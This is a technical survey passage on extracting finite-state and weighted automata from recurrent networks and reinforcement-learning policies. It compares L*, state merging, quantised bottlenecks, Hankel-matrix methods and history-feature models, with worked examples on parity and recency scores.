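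How well extraction works also depends on the kind of network. *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) found that for most architectures extraction got worse as the grammars became more complex, and that several of the more complicated architectures failed on the hardest grammars.

A network can also be trained to make extraction easier. In *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026) extracted transducers, automata that write some output for each input symbol, for tasks such as inflecting words. They added a training penalty that limits how far an update can push two hidden vectors apart, which addresses the old objection that nearby vectors can separate. After clustering, if one symbol often led from a cluster to two different clusters, they trained a small classifier to split the original cluster.

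For Cebuano inflection, the extracted transducer got 86.5% of unseen words right, the same as one linguistics students built by hand. It had 280 states, compared with 30 in the students' version. The method did much worse at turning spelling into sounds, with 20% accuracy for French. The sound of a letter can depend on the letters after it, as with the c in "cat" and "cent", but these networks produce each output before the next letter arrives.

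### Learning from queries

Weiss and colleagues avoided choosing the number of states in advance by using L\*, a 1987 algorithm that learns an automaton by querying a teacher. A membership query checks whether the target machine accepts a given string. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton matches the target and, if it doesn't, returns a counterexample, which is a string the proposed automaton gets wrong.

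The researcher answers a membership query by running the network on the string. L\* records the answers in a table with a row for each prefix and a column for each suffix. Each entry is the network's output after reading the prefix followed by the suffix, and prefixes with identical rows share a state. For parity, the empty suffix is enough to separate the empty prefix from the prefix 1. The prefixes 0 and 11 have the same row as the empty prefix, and 10 has the same row as 1, so L\*'s first hypothesis is the two-state machine.

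Equivalence queries are harder because nobody can test every string. Weiss and colleagues approximate them by comparing the proposed automaton with a coarse clustering of the network's hidden vectors. The clustering starts as a single cluster. They feed the same symbols to both and record which automaton state goes with which cluster. Suppose histories $w_1$ and $w_2$ fall in the same cluster but lead to different states of the automaton. Some suffix $s$ must then distinguish them, so they run the network on $w_1s$ and $w_2s$. If the network disagrees with the automaton on either string, that string is a counterexample, which L\* uses to extend its table. If the network agrees with the automaton on both, the cluster is too coarse, and a classifier splits it in two.

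Every state in the final automaton therefore reflects a real difference in the network's outputs. However, the automaton may not capture every such difference, because it can be consistent with the clustering even when both omit some of the network's behavior.

The method recovered all seven Tomita grammars from two-layer GRUs with 100 units per layer, in under two seconds each. Weiss and colleagues also trained 54 GRUs and other gated networks on randomly generated automata, and in 36 cases the method recovered exactly the right language.

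The method was also good at finding networks' mistakes. One GRU, trained to recognise balanced parentheses, correctly classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings. No finite automaton can recognise balanced parentheses at unlimited nesting depth, so each counterexample led L\* to add one more level to its automaton, up to eight levels within 400 seconds. When randomly sampled strings replaced the clustering, L\* reached only two levels. One of the counterexamples was an unbalanced string that the GRU wrongly accepted.

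L\* cannot tolerate noise. It is designed to reproduce all of the network's behaviour, including its mistakes, so a network that has generalised badly leads to a huge automaton. Weiss and colleagues trained a network to recognise simple email addresses, and it made no errors on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Extraction soon showed that the network wrongly accepted "25.net". After three minutes L\* proposed an automaton with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training strings was nearly random, and the next round ran out of time.

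The method also assumes yes-or-no outputs. To apply it to the bit-game GRU, a researcher would have to round each probability to a guess, which loses the graded responses that the history-feature models were fitted to.

### Merging states in a prefix tree

Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, extract automata without equivalence queries or a fixed number of clusters. They start with a prefix tree, a machine with a separate state for every prefix of every string in a sample. Each state stores the network's output and hidden vector after that prefix. The tree matches the network exactly on the sample but can't process any other string.

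They then merge two states if the network gives the same output at both and the cosine similarity of their hidden vectors is above $1-\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is a small tolerance. The merged state keeps the transitions of both. Merging a state with one of its descendants creates a loop, and loops let the machine handle strings of any length. A final minimisation removes redundant states without changing any output.

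In the parity network above, (0, 1) and (1, 0) have a cosine similarity of 0, so the merging step would keep them apart, but minimisation would join them. Minimisation alone would not be enough, because even a minimised tree covers only the strings in the sample.

The threshold has some theoretical support for networks whose units have settled near +1 or −1. If two such vectors with 100 units differ in just one unit, their cosine similarity is 0.98, so a $\kappa$ below 0.02 prevents them from being merged. For other networks, the choice is less clear. The merging rule compares the outputs at the two states but not the outputs after further symbols, so a loose threshold can merge histories that lead to different outputs later. If the threshold is too tight, much of the tree stays unmerged.

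Merrill and Tsilivis extracted correct automata for all seven Tomita grammars from simple recurrent networks with 100 units. Extraction worked better when they kept training a network after it reached perfect accuracy, because its hidden vectors continued to cluster.

Van Rossem and Saxe observed a similar change by extracting an automaton after every pass through the training data. Early in training on parity, the automaton grew into a complete tree, with a separate state for every training sequence. As the training loss reached zero, states began to merge, and the automaton eventually became finite. The network then became accurate on sequences of every length they tried, up to 10,000 symbols, although it had trained on sequences of at most ten.

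Training rewards correct outputs and doesn't directly reward merging. Van Rossem and Saxe explain it by continuity. Suppose two histories should lead to the same outputs, their hidden vectors are close, and only one of them gives the right answer so far. Moving the other vector towards it also corrects the other's output. In their approximate theory, two histories merge if they require the same outputs after every shared continuation in the training data and

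$$C < N \cdot G^{\,n-m}$$

Here $N$ is the number of shared continuations, $n$ is the length of the shortest one, and $m$ is the length of the shorter history. $G$ reflects the size of the initial weights, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the architecture. Since $G$ is less than 1, the right side grows with $m$, so longer histories merge more easily. In their experiment, all 103,460 pairs of histories that merged required the same future outputs.

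The finished network has redundant states because many short histories that could have merged never did. The number of states before minimisation therefore depends on the initial weights and the length of training as well as on the task.

State merging can also handle inputs that aren't symbols. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) extracts automata from networks that read real numbers. Each transition carries an interval instead of a single symbol. The researcher first divides the possible inputs into classes, and inputs in the same class follow the same branch of the prefix tree.

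On versions of the Tomita grammars with numbers in place of bits, the automata matched the networks on all the test data. These grammars depend only on whether each number is negative, so dividing the inputs at zero gives exactly the right classes. On a task without such a simple dividing point, the classes may be too coarse. Two sequences can then follow the same branch even though the network gives them different outputs, and the researcher has to start again with finer classes.

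### Quantising the memory of a policy

The methods described so far build a separate machine and compare it with the network. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) instead makes the network's own memory discrete while it is running. The method takes a trained policy and recordings of it playing, and returns a Moore machine, an automaton that attaches an action to each state.

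The main component is a quantised bottleneck. An encoder compresses the hidden vector into a few units, rounds each one to −1, 0 or 1, and passes the result to a decoder that tries to rebuild the original vector. Before rounding, the encoder applies

$$1.5\tanh(x) + 0.5\tanh(-3x)$$

which is flat around $x=0$ and so makes the middle value easier to learn. Rounding itself gives training no useful slope to follow, so the training procedure ignores it when computing gradients.

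Koul and colleagues train one bottleneck on the hidden vectors and another on the features the network computes from its observations. They insert both into the network, so that all of its memory passes through a discrete code. If this makes the policy worse, they train it to match the original network's action probabilities. They then run the modified network, record the codes that occur and the transitions between them, and minimise the resulting automaton.

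They tested the method on ten-unit GRUs trained on the Tomita grammars. The table gives the number of states with a 16-unit bottleneck, next to the sizes Slimi and colleagues obtained by merging on the same grammars.

| Strings the grammar accepts | Koul: before minimising | Koul: after minimising | Slimi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1s | 28 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 repeated | 14 | 3 | 2 |
| No odd run of 0s after an odd run of 1s | 39 | 5 | 4 |
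| No 000 | 18 | 4 | 3 |
| Even numbers of 0s and of 1s | 316 | 4 | 4 |
| Numbers of 0s and 1s differ by a multiple of 3 | 518 | 11 | 3 |
| 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s | 107 | 5 | 4 |

The quantised machines were 100% accurate on every grammar except the one about multiples of 3, where both the machine and the original network scored 99%. That grammar needs only three states. The machine's eight extra states may reproduce the network's mistakes, or they may be a product of the bottleneck.

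Most of the other differences between the two methods come from how states are counted. Five of the grammars have a "dead" state, from which no continuation can lead to acceptance, and a machine can include this state or leave out the transitions into it. With an eight-unit bottleneck, the method failed on the grammar about even numbers, producing 115 states after minimising and reaching 96% accuracy.

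Koul and colleagues also applied the method to policies for six Atari games. Minimisation reduced one machine for Pong from 373 states and 372 observation codes to 3 states and 10 observation codes. The machine scored 21, the same as the original network. The three states correspond to the three actions, and each observation leads to the same state whatever the previous state was, so Koul and colleagues concluded that the policy needs no memory. A Moore machine needs at least one state for each action it takes, so the number of states overstates the memory the policy uses.

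The Bowling machines had only one observation code, so they played a fixed sequence of actions regardless of what was on the screen. One bottleneck setting gave 33 states and another gave 24, although both machines scored 60, so the number of states is not determined by the original network alone.

Quantisation failed in rare situations. The original Breakout policy scored 773, but the best quantised version scored 423. After clearing the first set of bricks, the player has to press a button to continue. The bottlenecks' training data contained few examples of this situation, so they reproduced it poorly and the quantised policy never pressed the button.

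### What minimisation can hide

The Pong machine is small enough to draw but still hard to interpret. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021) looked at the screens that led to a single state in the minimised machines for Pong and Bowling, and found that they showed situations a person would consider quite different. Minimisation preserves the machine's behaviour, but it may merge states that play different roles in the policy's strategy.

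Gaps in the data probably make this worse. Whether two states are equivalent depends on every possible input, but the researchers recorded only the transitions that occurred in play. One of Danesh and colleagues' Pong machines had 383 states and 369 observation codes, so its transition table had about 141,000 entries, most of them probably empty. If the minimiser can fill the empty entries with any value, it can merge states that the network would have treated differently.

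To avoid this, they start from the full machine and simplify the diagram without merging states by their behaviour. They replace each unbranched sequence of states with a single arrow, combine parallel arrows, and unroll loops that the policy goes round only once. This leaves the decision points, which are the states where the next state depends on the observation. For each decision point, they highlight the parts of the image that account for the choice of branch.

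They then remove all but one branch at a decision point and check whether the policy still scores as well. The table shows some of the results.

| Task | Decision points in the full machine | After removing branches | In the minimal machine | Score: full, reduced, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 2 | 0 | 4 | 21, 21, 21 |
| Pac-Man | 43 | 0 | 21 | 3060, 3060, 3060 |
| Space Invaders | 102 | 0 | 30 | 1820, 1820, 1820 |
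| Balancing a pole | 7 | 2 | 3 | 500, 500, 500 |
| Lunar Lander | 249 | 230 | 19 | 205, 197, 147 |

Removing every decision point did not noticeably lower the score in any of the seven Atari games studied. The minimal Pong machine appears to react to the screen in every state, yet a fixed sequence of actions does just as well. In Lunar Lander, minimisation lowered the score by more than a quarter, which suggests that the minimal machine was not equivalent to the full one.

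Koul and colleagues concluded that the Pong policy reacts to the screen without using memory, but the later analysis reduced a Pong policy to a sequence of actions that ignores the screen. Both descriptions fit because these versions of the games are deterministic. If the policy always plays the same way, the same screens appear at the same times in every game, so the screen and the time step predict the next action equally well. Random changes to the game would distinguish the two explanations.

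Removing branches tests what is needed for the score, which can differ from what the network uses. The Space Invaders machine branched on its observations in 102 states. Those branches affect its actions, so they belong to the policy's state even if they don't raise the score.

### Controllers with a guaranteed score

For some purposes, an extracted automaton only needs to perform as well as the network. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extracted automata to obtain performance guarantees. Their tasks are planning problems in which the agent can't see the full situation but the researcher has an exact model of it. Researchers can only estimate a recurrent policy's expected reward by simulation, because its memory is continuous. But combining a finite-state controller with the model gives a finite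 Markov chain, from which standard software can calculate the expected reward.

They extracted controllers from a trained policy's recorded observations and actions in two ways, without looking at its hidden vectors. The first used Alergia, an algorithm that builds a prefix tree and merges two states if a statistical test finds no difference in the actions that follow. The second trained another network to imitate the policy using a memory with a fixed number of discrete states. Both methods allow controllers with random actions and random memory updates.

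On a network-scheduling problem, the recurrent policy's average reward was −12.56. A controller with 3 memory states achieved −12.71, and Alergia's controllers, with 11 states on average, achieved −13.76. On a maze, the recurrent policy scored 8.86. Both kinds of controller scored about 8.5, the first with 3 states and Alergia's with 20. These controllers choose each action from both the memory state and the current observation, so they need fewer states than a Moore machine would.

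As with the Atari machines, a close score doesn't show that the recurrent policy itself has only three memory states.

Hudák and colleagues also studied a harder problem, in which one controller must handle thousands of variants of a task. In one benchmark, the gap between the recurrent policy and the extracted controller grew as the policy improved. When they replaced the imitating network's discrete memory with a continuous one and kept the rest of the method the same, the gap disappeared, so the limit on memory had caused it. A similar check could help with other extraction methods, because it distinguishes a shortage of states from a failure of training.

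### Automata from the behaviour of language-model agents

Alergia needs only records of behaviour, so it also works for systems whose internal state is unavailable. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) applied it to an agent that uses a language model to test the security of computers. The agent's commands and the computer's replies vary too much to serve as symbols, so a language model sorted them into categories, such as "looked up user permissions" and "found something exploitable". Alergia then learned a Markov chain from the sequences of categories.

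The researchers recorded 20 attempts on each of 12 deliberately vulnerable machines. In one simple scenario, the agent used the weakness immediately after finding it in only 30% of cases. In the rest, it explored further first. Percentages like this are rough because there were so few attempts.

They also used the chains to advise a weaker model, which succeeded in 3 of 60 attempts without help. They tried four ways of giving it information from the chains. The best raised the number of successes to 17, and the worst lowered it to 1.

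The states in these chains describe the agent and the computer together, so they can't be read as the agent's memory. Two histories may differ because the computer responded differently. The categories also limit what the method can find, since any detail they leave out is lost before the learning starts.

### Weighted automata and the Hankel matrix

A finite automaton suits a network that makes a few sharp distinctions, but not a memory that fades gradually, such as a recency score. A weighted automaton replaces the list of states with a vector of $k$ numbers. It has a starting vector $v$, one $k \times k$ matrix for each symbol, and a column of output weights $u$. Its output after the symbols $x_1, \dots, x_n$ is

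$$f(x_1 \dots x_n) = v\,M_{x_1} M_{x_2} \cdots M_{x_n}\,u$$

The smallest number of dimensions $k$ that such a machine needs equals the rank of the Hankel matrix. This matrix has a row for every prefix $p$ and a column for every suffix $s$, and each entry is the output after $p$ followed by $s$. Its rank is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a weighted sum of the others.

One direction follows from the formula. If $M_p$ is the product of the matrices for the symbols in $p$, then

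$$f(ps) = (v M_p)(M_s u)$$

So each entry is the product of a row of $k$ numbers that depends only on the prefix and a column of $k$ numbers that depends only on the suffix. The table's rank is therefore at most $k$.

For the other direction, suppose the rank is $k$ and choose $k$ prefixes whose rows generate all the others. Appending a symbol to one of these prefixes gives another prefix, whose row is a weighted sum of the $k$ chosen rows. Those weights form one row of the matrix for that symbol. The outputs after the chosen prefixes give $u$, and the weights that produce the row for the empty prefix give $v$.

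The table used by L\* is a finite piece of this matrix. L\* counts distinct rows, which are states, whereas the rank is the number of linearly independent rows, which gives the number of dimensions. These can differ. For example, if the output for parity is 0 when the number of 1s is even and 1 when it is odd, the rows for the empty prefix and the prefix 1 begin as follows.

| Prefix | Empty suffix | Suffix 1 |
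|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Neither row is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2. If the outputs are +1 for even and −1 for odd, the rows become (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The second is −1 times the first, so the rank is 1. A single number that changes sign at every 1 is then enough to track parity, although the finite automaton still needs two states.

For a recency score, the difference is much larger. If $|s|$ is the length of the suffix, and all scores start at 0, the unigram score for 1 satisfies

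$$Q_1(ps) = (1-\alpha)^{|s|}\,Q_1(p) + Q_1(s)$$

Every row is a weighted sum of the same two rows, $(1-\alpha)^{|s|}$ and $Q_1(s)$, so the rank is 2. The weighted automaton stores the score and a constant 1. Different histories produce different scores, so a finite automaton would need infinitely many states to store the score. The matrix of string probabilities for a two-state HMM also has rank at most 2, even though the belief state can take infinitely many values.

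The table's rank depends on which output it contains. If a GLM uses only the score $Q_1$, the table has rank 2 when filled with log-odds but infinite rank when filled with probabilities, because the logistic function is nonlinear and no finite set of rows can be linearly combined to give all the others. So log-odds are the natural first choice for a network that outputs probabilities.

To apply this to a network, a researcher fills in a finite part of the table and estimates its rank. For example, there are 255 bit strings of up to seven bits, including the empty one. Using them as both prefixes and suffixes gives about 65,000 entries, which a small GRU can compute quickly. A singular value decomposition splits the table into components ordered by size. If a few components account for nearly all of the table, their number is an estimate of $k$, and the researcher can construct the matrices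 from them. Merrill and Tsilivis mention work from 2021 that extracted weighted automata this way, and Slimi and colleagues consider such automata better suited to probabilistic behaviour than deterministic ones are.

The estimate can be too low if part of the network's memory affects only longer sequences, since a finite piece of the table can't have a higher rank than the whole. It can also be ambiguous, because a GRU's update isn't linear and the components may shrink gradually without a clear cut-off, so the researcher has to choose a tolerance. Small errors in the matrices can then grow over a long sequence, because the model multiplies the vector by a matrix at every symbol.

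A weighted automaton is harder to interpret than a finite automaton. Any invertible change of coordinates for its state vector gives another weighted automaton with the same outputs, so the individual numbers in the vector have no fixed meaning.

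## History-feature models and automata compared

History-feature models and automata have the same three parts. Each has a state $s_t$ that summarises the history, an update $U$ that combines the old state with the new input, and a readout $R$ that turns the state into an output:

$$s_t = U(s_{t-1}, x_t) \qquad\qquad \text{output}_t = R(s_t)$$

A GRU has this form too. The methods differ in which parts the researcher fixes by hand and which parts come from the network.

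| Model | State | Update | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-feature model | Named features | Fixed by hand, apart from $\alpha$ | Learned weighted sum |
| Finite automaton | One of finitely many labels | Learned table | Learned output for each label |
| Weighted automaton | A vector of $k$ numbers | One learned matrix per symbol | Learned weighted sum |
| GRU | The hidden vector | Learned and nonlinear | Learned weighted sum |

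The weighted automaton is closest to the network. *Connecting Weighted Automata, Tensor Networks and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning* (2020) shows that, on sequences of symbols, weighted automata can compute exactly the same functions as recurrent networks that multiply the input by the previous state and apply no nonlinearity.

A GLM can reproduce any finite automaton's outputs if it has one feature per state, equal to 1 when the machine is in that state and 0 otherwise. The weight on each feature is then the log-odds for that state. The two methods therefore differ in the memory they can use rather than in the readout. In a history-feature model, someone has to think of the memory in advance, though it can be continuous. Automaton extraction can find an unexpected memory but has to make it discrete.

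### The features as machines

Tracking the last $n$ bits takes an automaton with $2^n$ states, if missing bits at the start of a sequence count as 0s. A run length capped at 10 needs 20 states, one for each combination of length and bit. An uncapped run length is a counter, so no finite automaton can store it. A weighted automaton can store it with three numbers: a constant 1, the length of the current run of 1s and the length of the current run of 0s. When a 1 arrives, the run of 1s grows by one and the run of 0s resets to 0, and both updates are linear. A recency score is a real number that is different for every history.

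An automaton can need many states to compute a feature that has few values. Suppose a policy depends on how many of the last 14 bits were 1s. The count has only 15 possible values, but to update it the automaton must store enough to tell whether the bit leaving the window is a 1. Two different windows with the same count will give different counts after some shared continuation, so the automaton needs all $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ states.

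Approximating the count doesn't always save much memory. Feng and Meng studied a source in which each bit is a noisy copy of the one $n$ steps earlier. They proved that tracking the count to within a fixed average error takes memory proportional to $n$, although the count itself fits in about $\log_2 n$ bits. A recency score doesn't need this much memory because old bits fade gradually instead of leaving the window all at once.

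### One recency score

A history-feature model needs one feature and one decay rate to reproduce exactly a policy that depends only on $Q_1$, with $\alpha = 0.2$, a weight of 4 and a constant of −2.

An automaton that stores recent bits can keep only a fixed number of them. If it keeps 14, it has $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ states, and the older bits carry $0.8^{14} = 4.4\%$ of the total weight. This is the shortest window that brings their weight below 5%. Setting the missing part of $Q_1$ to the midpoint of its possible range keeps the error in $Q_1$ to at most 0.022. The error in the guess probability is also at most 0.022, because the logistic function's slope never exceeds 1/4.

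Most of those states are unnecessary, since many different windows give nearly the same score. A better automaton stores the score itself, rounded to a grid with spacing $d$. At each step it applies the usual update to the rounded score and rounds again. If $e$ is the largest possible gap between the rounded and exact scores, the update shrinks the gap to $0.8e$ and rounding adds at most $d/2$:

$$e' \le 0.8\,e + \frac{d}{2}$$

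The gap therefore never exceeds $\frac{d/2}{0.2} = 2.5d$. Feng and Meng use the same kind of recursion to bound the error of a rounded belief state. With 115 grid points, $d = 1/114$, so the error is at most 0.022, the same bound as for the 14-bit window.

| Automaton | States | Largest possible error in $Q_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Last 7 bits | 128 | 0.105 |
| Last 14 bits | 16,384 | 0.022 |
| Rounded score | 115 | 0.022 |

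A finite automaton needs at least 23 states to reach this accuracy. This is because the possible scores for $\alpha = 0.2$ come arbitrarily close to every number from 0 to 1, and a state with a single output can cover a range of only 0.044.

The size gap between the two designs widens as the permitted error $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The rounded machine needs about $1/(2\alpha\varepsilon)$ states, so halving the error doubles its size. The window machine needs about three more bits to halve the error, which makes it more than eight times as large.

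Rounding also limits how high the score can rise during a long run of 1s. The exact score approaches 1, but the rounded score stops at 0.982 because the next increase is too small to change the rounded value. From then on, the machine doesn't track how much longer the run lasts. An extraction algorithm has to infer a grouping like this from the network's outputs or hidden vectors, and it may well return a larger machine.

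### Parity

Parity is the opposite case. An automaton can compute it with two states, but a GLM on n-gram scores can't fit it at all when the bits are random and the sequence is longer than $n$.

To prove this, code each bit as $s_i = +1$ for a 0 and $s_i = -1$ for a 1. The parity of $T$ bits is then the product $\chi = s_1 s_2 \cdots s_T$, which is +1 if the number of 1s is even. Let $g$ be any function of the bits that ignores at least one of them, say bit $j$. Because the bits are independent and fair,

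$$\mathbb{E}[\chi\, g] = \mathbb{E}[s_j]\;\mathbb{E}\Big[g \prod_{i \ne j} s_i\Big] = 0$$

since $s_j$ averages 0. The average of $\chi$ is also 0, so $\chi$ and $g$ are uncorrelated.

An n-gram score depends on the whole sequence, but it is a weighted sum of terms that each depend on only $n$ bits, since each indicates whether an n-gram occurred at one position. If $T > n$, every term is uncorrelated with parity, and so is any weighted sum of them. The best linear fit is therefore a constant, with $R^2 = 0$. A logistic fit does no better, because the cross-entropy is convex in the weights and its gradient is zero at the constant model.

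Adding more features of the same kind doesn't help. Each term in a product of two trigram scores involves at most six bits, so these products can't represent the parity of a longer sequence. On the complete set of 15-bit sequences that Godara and colleagues generated, a trigram model with all pairwise products would still have an $R^2$ of exactly 0 for a parity policy.

Even a more flexible readout can't recover parity from recency scores at every length, because the scores preserve the whole history only if their precision is unlimited. After a run of $T$ 1s, a score that started at 0 equals $1 - 0.8^T$, which approaches 1 while the parity keeps alternating. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic the score stops changing after about 70 steps. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024) proves a more general result for linear recurrences, which multiply the old state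 by a number or matrix and add a term for the new input. In finite precision, even several layers of these recurrences can't compute parity at every length if all the multipliers (for matrices, the eigenvalues) are zero or positive. This result covers recency scores, whose multiplier is $1-\alpha$. *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (2025) explains that the proof uses the same input, an unbroken run of 1s, on which the state converges.

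One extra feature, a sign that flips whenever a 1 arrives, would let the history-feature model track parity. The researcher would have to suspect parity before adding this feature, whereas automaton extraction can find parity without that guess.

The list might also contain parity by accident. If the network guesses the parity of the bits so far, its last guess multiplied by the last bit, both coded as ±1, gives its next guess. A GLM with that product as a feature would fit perfectly because the recorded guess already contains the parity of the earlier bits. Feeding the network random guesses, as suggested earlier, removes this shortcut.

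Some automaton methods would also fail. Shalizi and Shalizi's algorithm, CSSR, starts with one state and adds more when a statistical test shows that longer suffixes change the prediction. It works only if each state has a finite suffix that identifies it. Their "even process", in which Bs come in pairs between As, meets this condition because every A reveals the state. For parity, no suffix of the input bits reveals the state, so a method has to follow the history from its start or use the hidden vector.

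### A belief about a hidden state

Predicting an HMM's output falls between these cases. The exact belief can take infinitely many values, so a finite automaton can only approximate it. Recency scores don't match it either, because the belief update is nonlinear. A weighted automaton can track the unnormalised belief exactly.

Take the earlier source that switches one time in ten and emits a 1 with probability 0.9 in state 1 and 0.1 in state 2. The automaton starts with the vector $v = (0.5, 0.5)$ and multiplies it by one of two matrices:

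$$M_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.81 & 0.09 \\ 0.01 & 0.09 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad M_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.09 & 0.01 \\ 0.09 & 0.81 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each entry is the probability of emitting the bit from the row's state and then moving to the column's state. For example, the top left entry of $M_1$ is $0.9 \times 0.9$.

| History | $v$ | Sum | First entry ÷ sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.410, 0.090) | 0.500 | 0.820 |
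| 11 | (0.333, 0.045) | 0.378 | 0.881 |
| 110 | (0.0340, 0.0398) | 0.0738 | 0.461 |

The sum is the probability of the whole string, and the last column is the exact belief. Dai and colleagues write the next-symbol probabilities as a linear function of the belief, so two numbers and one division give the ideal prediction after any history.

To extract this machine from a network, the researcher must tabulate the right output. If the network's guess probability is its estimate of the next bit, the product of its probabilities for the bits that occurred is its probability for the string. For an ideal predictor of a known two-state source, these products form the low-rank table of string probabilities described earlier. The log-odds of the next guess, which suit a recency score, don't have this structure.

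Without normalisation, the vector also shrinks at every step. After 49 bits from this source, its sum is typically around $5 \times 10^{-12}$. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the natural linear representation of a belief can decay exponentially. In one example, a program repeatedly swaps two variables with probability one half and then prints one of them. If every printed value shows that the variables are in their original order, each swap and print halves the vector. Rescaling the vector after each step fixes this without changing the belief, but makes the update nonlinear. A GRU can learn a nonlinear update that keeps its numbers in range.

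Some HMMs have an exact linear update for the log-odds instead. Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for sources whose hidden state moves in a fixed order. In the bit game's task 3, the two states alternate, so the log-odds $\ell$ that the source is in the first state follow

$$\ell \leftarrow -\ell + \text{evidence from the new bit}$$

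as long as no bit rules out a state completely. This is a running total with a multiplier of −1. A researcher could therefore add "whose turn it is" to a history-feature model as a score that changes sign at every step, although the GLM would still respond too strongly when the score became large.

For sources that depart from the fixed order with a small probability $\varepsilon$, Zhao and colleagues multiply the total by $1-\delta$ at each step. With a suitable $\delta$, the probability of choosing the wrong state scales as $\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$, the best rate any method can achieve. When two symmetric states persist instead of alternating, this filter is a rescaled unigram recency score, which helps explain why such scores detect rare switches well. The result covers only the choice of the most likely state, and the filter's probabilities can still be wrong.

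An automaton that generates its own sequence needs more states than one that only reads, such as Feng and Meng's 29-state predictor described earlier. A machine that emits bits and updates its state only from them accumulates rounding errors. Feng and Meng's construction used 257 states for 100 bits and 3,139 for 10,000 to keep the probability of every possible continuation equally accurate. If the machine instead drew a hidden state at random from its belief distribution and then ran the original HMM, 31 states were enough at any length.

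### Data and graded responses

A few hundred varied histories are enough to fit a GLM with one $\alpha$ and a handful of weights. Learning an automaton requires examples of every transition, including those from rare states, and the 115-state machine above has 230 transitions.

The difference matters more when the researcher has only records of behaviour than when they can query a frozen network as often as they like. Shalizi and Shalizi note that $N$ observations can support reliable estimates only for histories shorter than about $\log_2 N / h$ symbols, where $h$ is the source's unpredictability in bits per symbol. If the bits are random, 5,000 observations support histories of about 12 bits, which is too short for the 14-bit window, but they are ample for estimating one decay rate.

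Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019), in *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, mention a method that needs about 13 million samples to learn a probabilistic automaton with two states and two symbols. Their own method queries the network for exact probabilities. It adapts their earlier L\* method, which could handle only yes-or-no outputs, to networks that predict the next symbol. Each state of the resulting automaton has a probability for every next symbol.

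The adaptation treats two probabilities as equal if they differ by at most a tolerance $t$. A tolerance doesn't give a unique grouping of histories, so Weiss and colleagues put histories in the same state only if the probabilities for every pair are within the tolerance after every suffix tested. They also split states until each symbol leads from a state to only one next state. The user can stop the process early and still get an automaton.

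Their automata often predicted better than weighted automata extracted from the same networks. Their automata also always give valid probabilities, while the usual method for extracting a weighted automaton can produce negative probabilities. Tabulating log-odds avoids that problem for a two-action policy, since any real number used as log-odds converts to a valid probability.

### Large alphabets and readability

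With 66 symbols, there are 4,356 bigrams and 287,496 trigrams, so a complete set of n-gram features soon becomes impractical. A 100-state automaton has 6,600 transitions, and a ten-dimensional weighted automaton has the same number of matrix entries. Both counts grow only in proportion to the alphabet, but many of the transitions may never occur in the data. *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages* (2022) fills in missing transitions using the distances between the automaton's states, and reports closer agreement with the networks on two language datasets. A history-feature model can avoid the problem if the researcher knows how to group the symbols, for example by tracking only whether each one repeats the last.

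An automaton with few memory states can still be hard to read. In one of Hudák and colleagues' planning problems, a controller with three memory states reached its goal with probability 0.84, compared with 0.85 for the recurrent network. But the problem has about 158,000 possible observations, so the controller's table can have up to 474,000 rows. A GLM's features are named from the start, but someone has to work out what each automaton state means. However, a ten-state transition diagram can show a whole strategy, which is hard to see in a list of correlated weights.

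### Formal verification

Finite automata are the easiest to verify because software can check every reachable state. Verification time still depends on size, and some of the larger controllers that Hudák and colleagues extracted took six times as long to verify as their smaller ones.

A researcher can prove some properties of a history-feature model without search. In the one-score policy above, changing a bit $k$ steps back changes the log-odds by exactly $4 \times 0.2 \times 0.8^k$, whatever the other bits are. For a bit more than 13 steps back, the change is at most 0.035. For other properties, the researcher can round the score, verify the resulting automaton and allow for the known rounding error.

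In either case, the guarantee covers the copy. It extends to the network only if the researcher can also bound the difference between the copy's and the network's outputs on every history, which held-out tests can't do.

### What failure reveals

When a GLM fits badly, its errors show which histories it handles wrongly, but not what memory the model lacks. Query-based extraction gives a specific string on which the network and the automaton disagree.

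If the number of states an automaton needs keeps growing as the tolerance shrinks, the network probably has a graded memory, and a history-feature model or a weighted automaton is worth trying. For example, the one-score policy's probabilities run from 0.12 to 0.88, so an automaton needs at least 16 states with a tolerance of 0.05 and at least 31 with 0.025. In contrast, a policy that guesses 1 with probability 0.9 or 0.1 depending on parity needs two states at either tolerance.

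*Recurrent Neural Language Models as Probabilistic Finite-state Automata* (Svete and Cotterell, 2023) proves that, to represent an arbitrary deterministic automaton, a simple recurrent network needs a number of units at least proportional to the number of states times the number of symbols. The result doesn't cover GRUs, but it suggests that if an automaton extracted from a seven-unit network has hundreds of states, they are unlikely to represent hundreds of unrelated facts.

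Incomplete training can also produce a large automaton. *On the Computational Complexity and Formal Hierarchy* (2023) describes networks trained until they had perfect validation accuracy on five consecutive passes. The automata extracted from them were unstable and had so many states that minimising them was very slow. Before concluding that a network has a complicated memory, it makes sense to train it for longer and extract again.

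### The missing experiment

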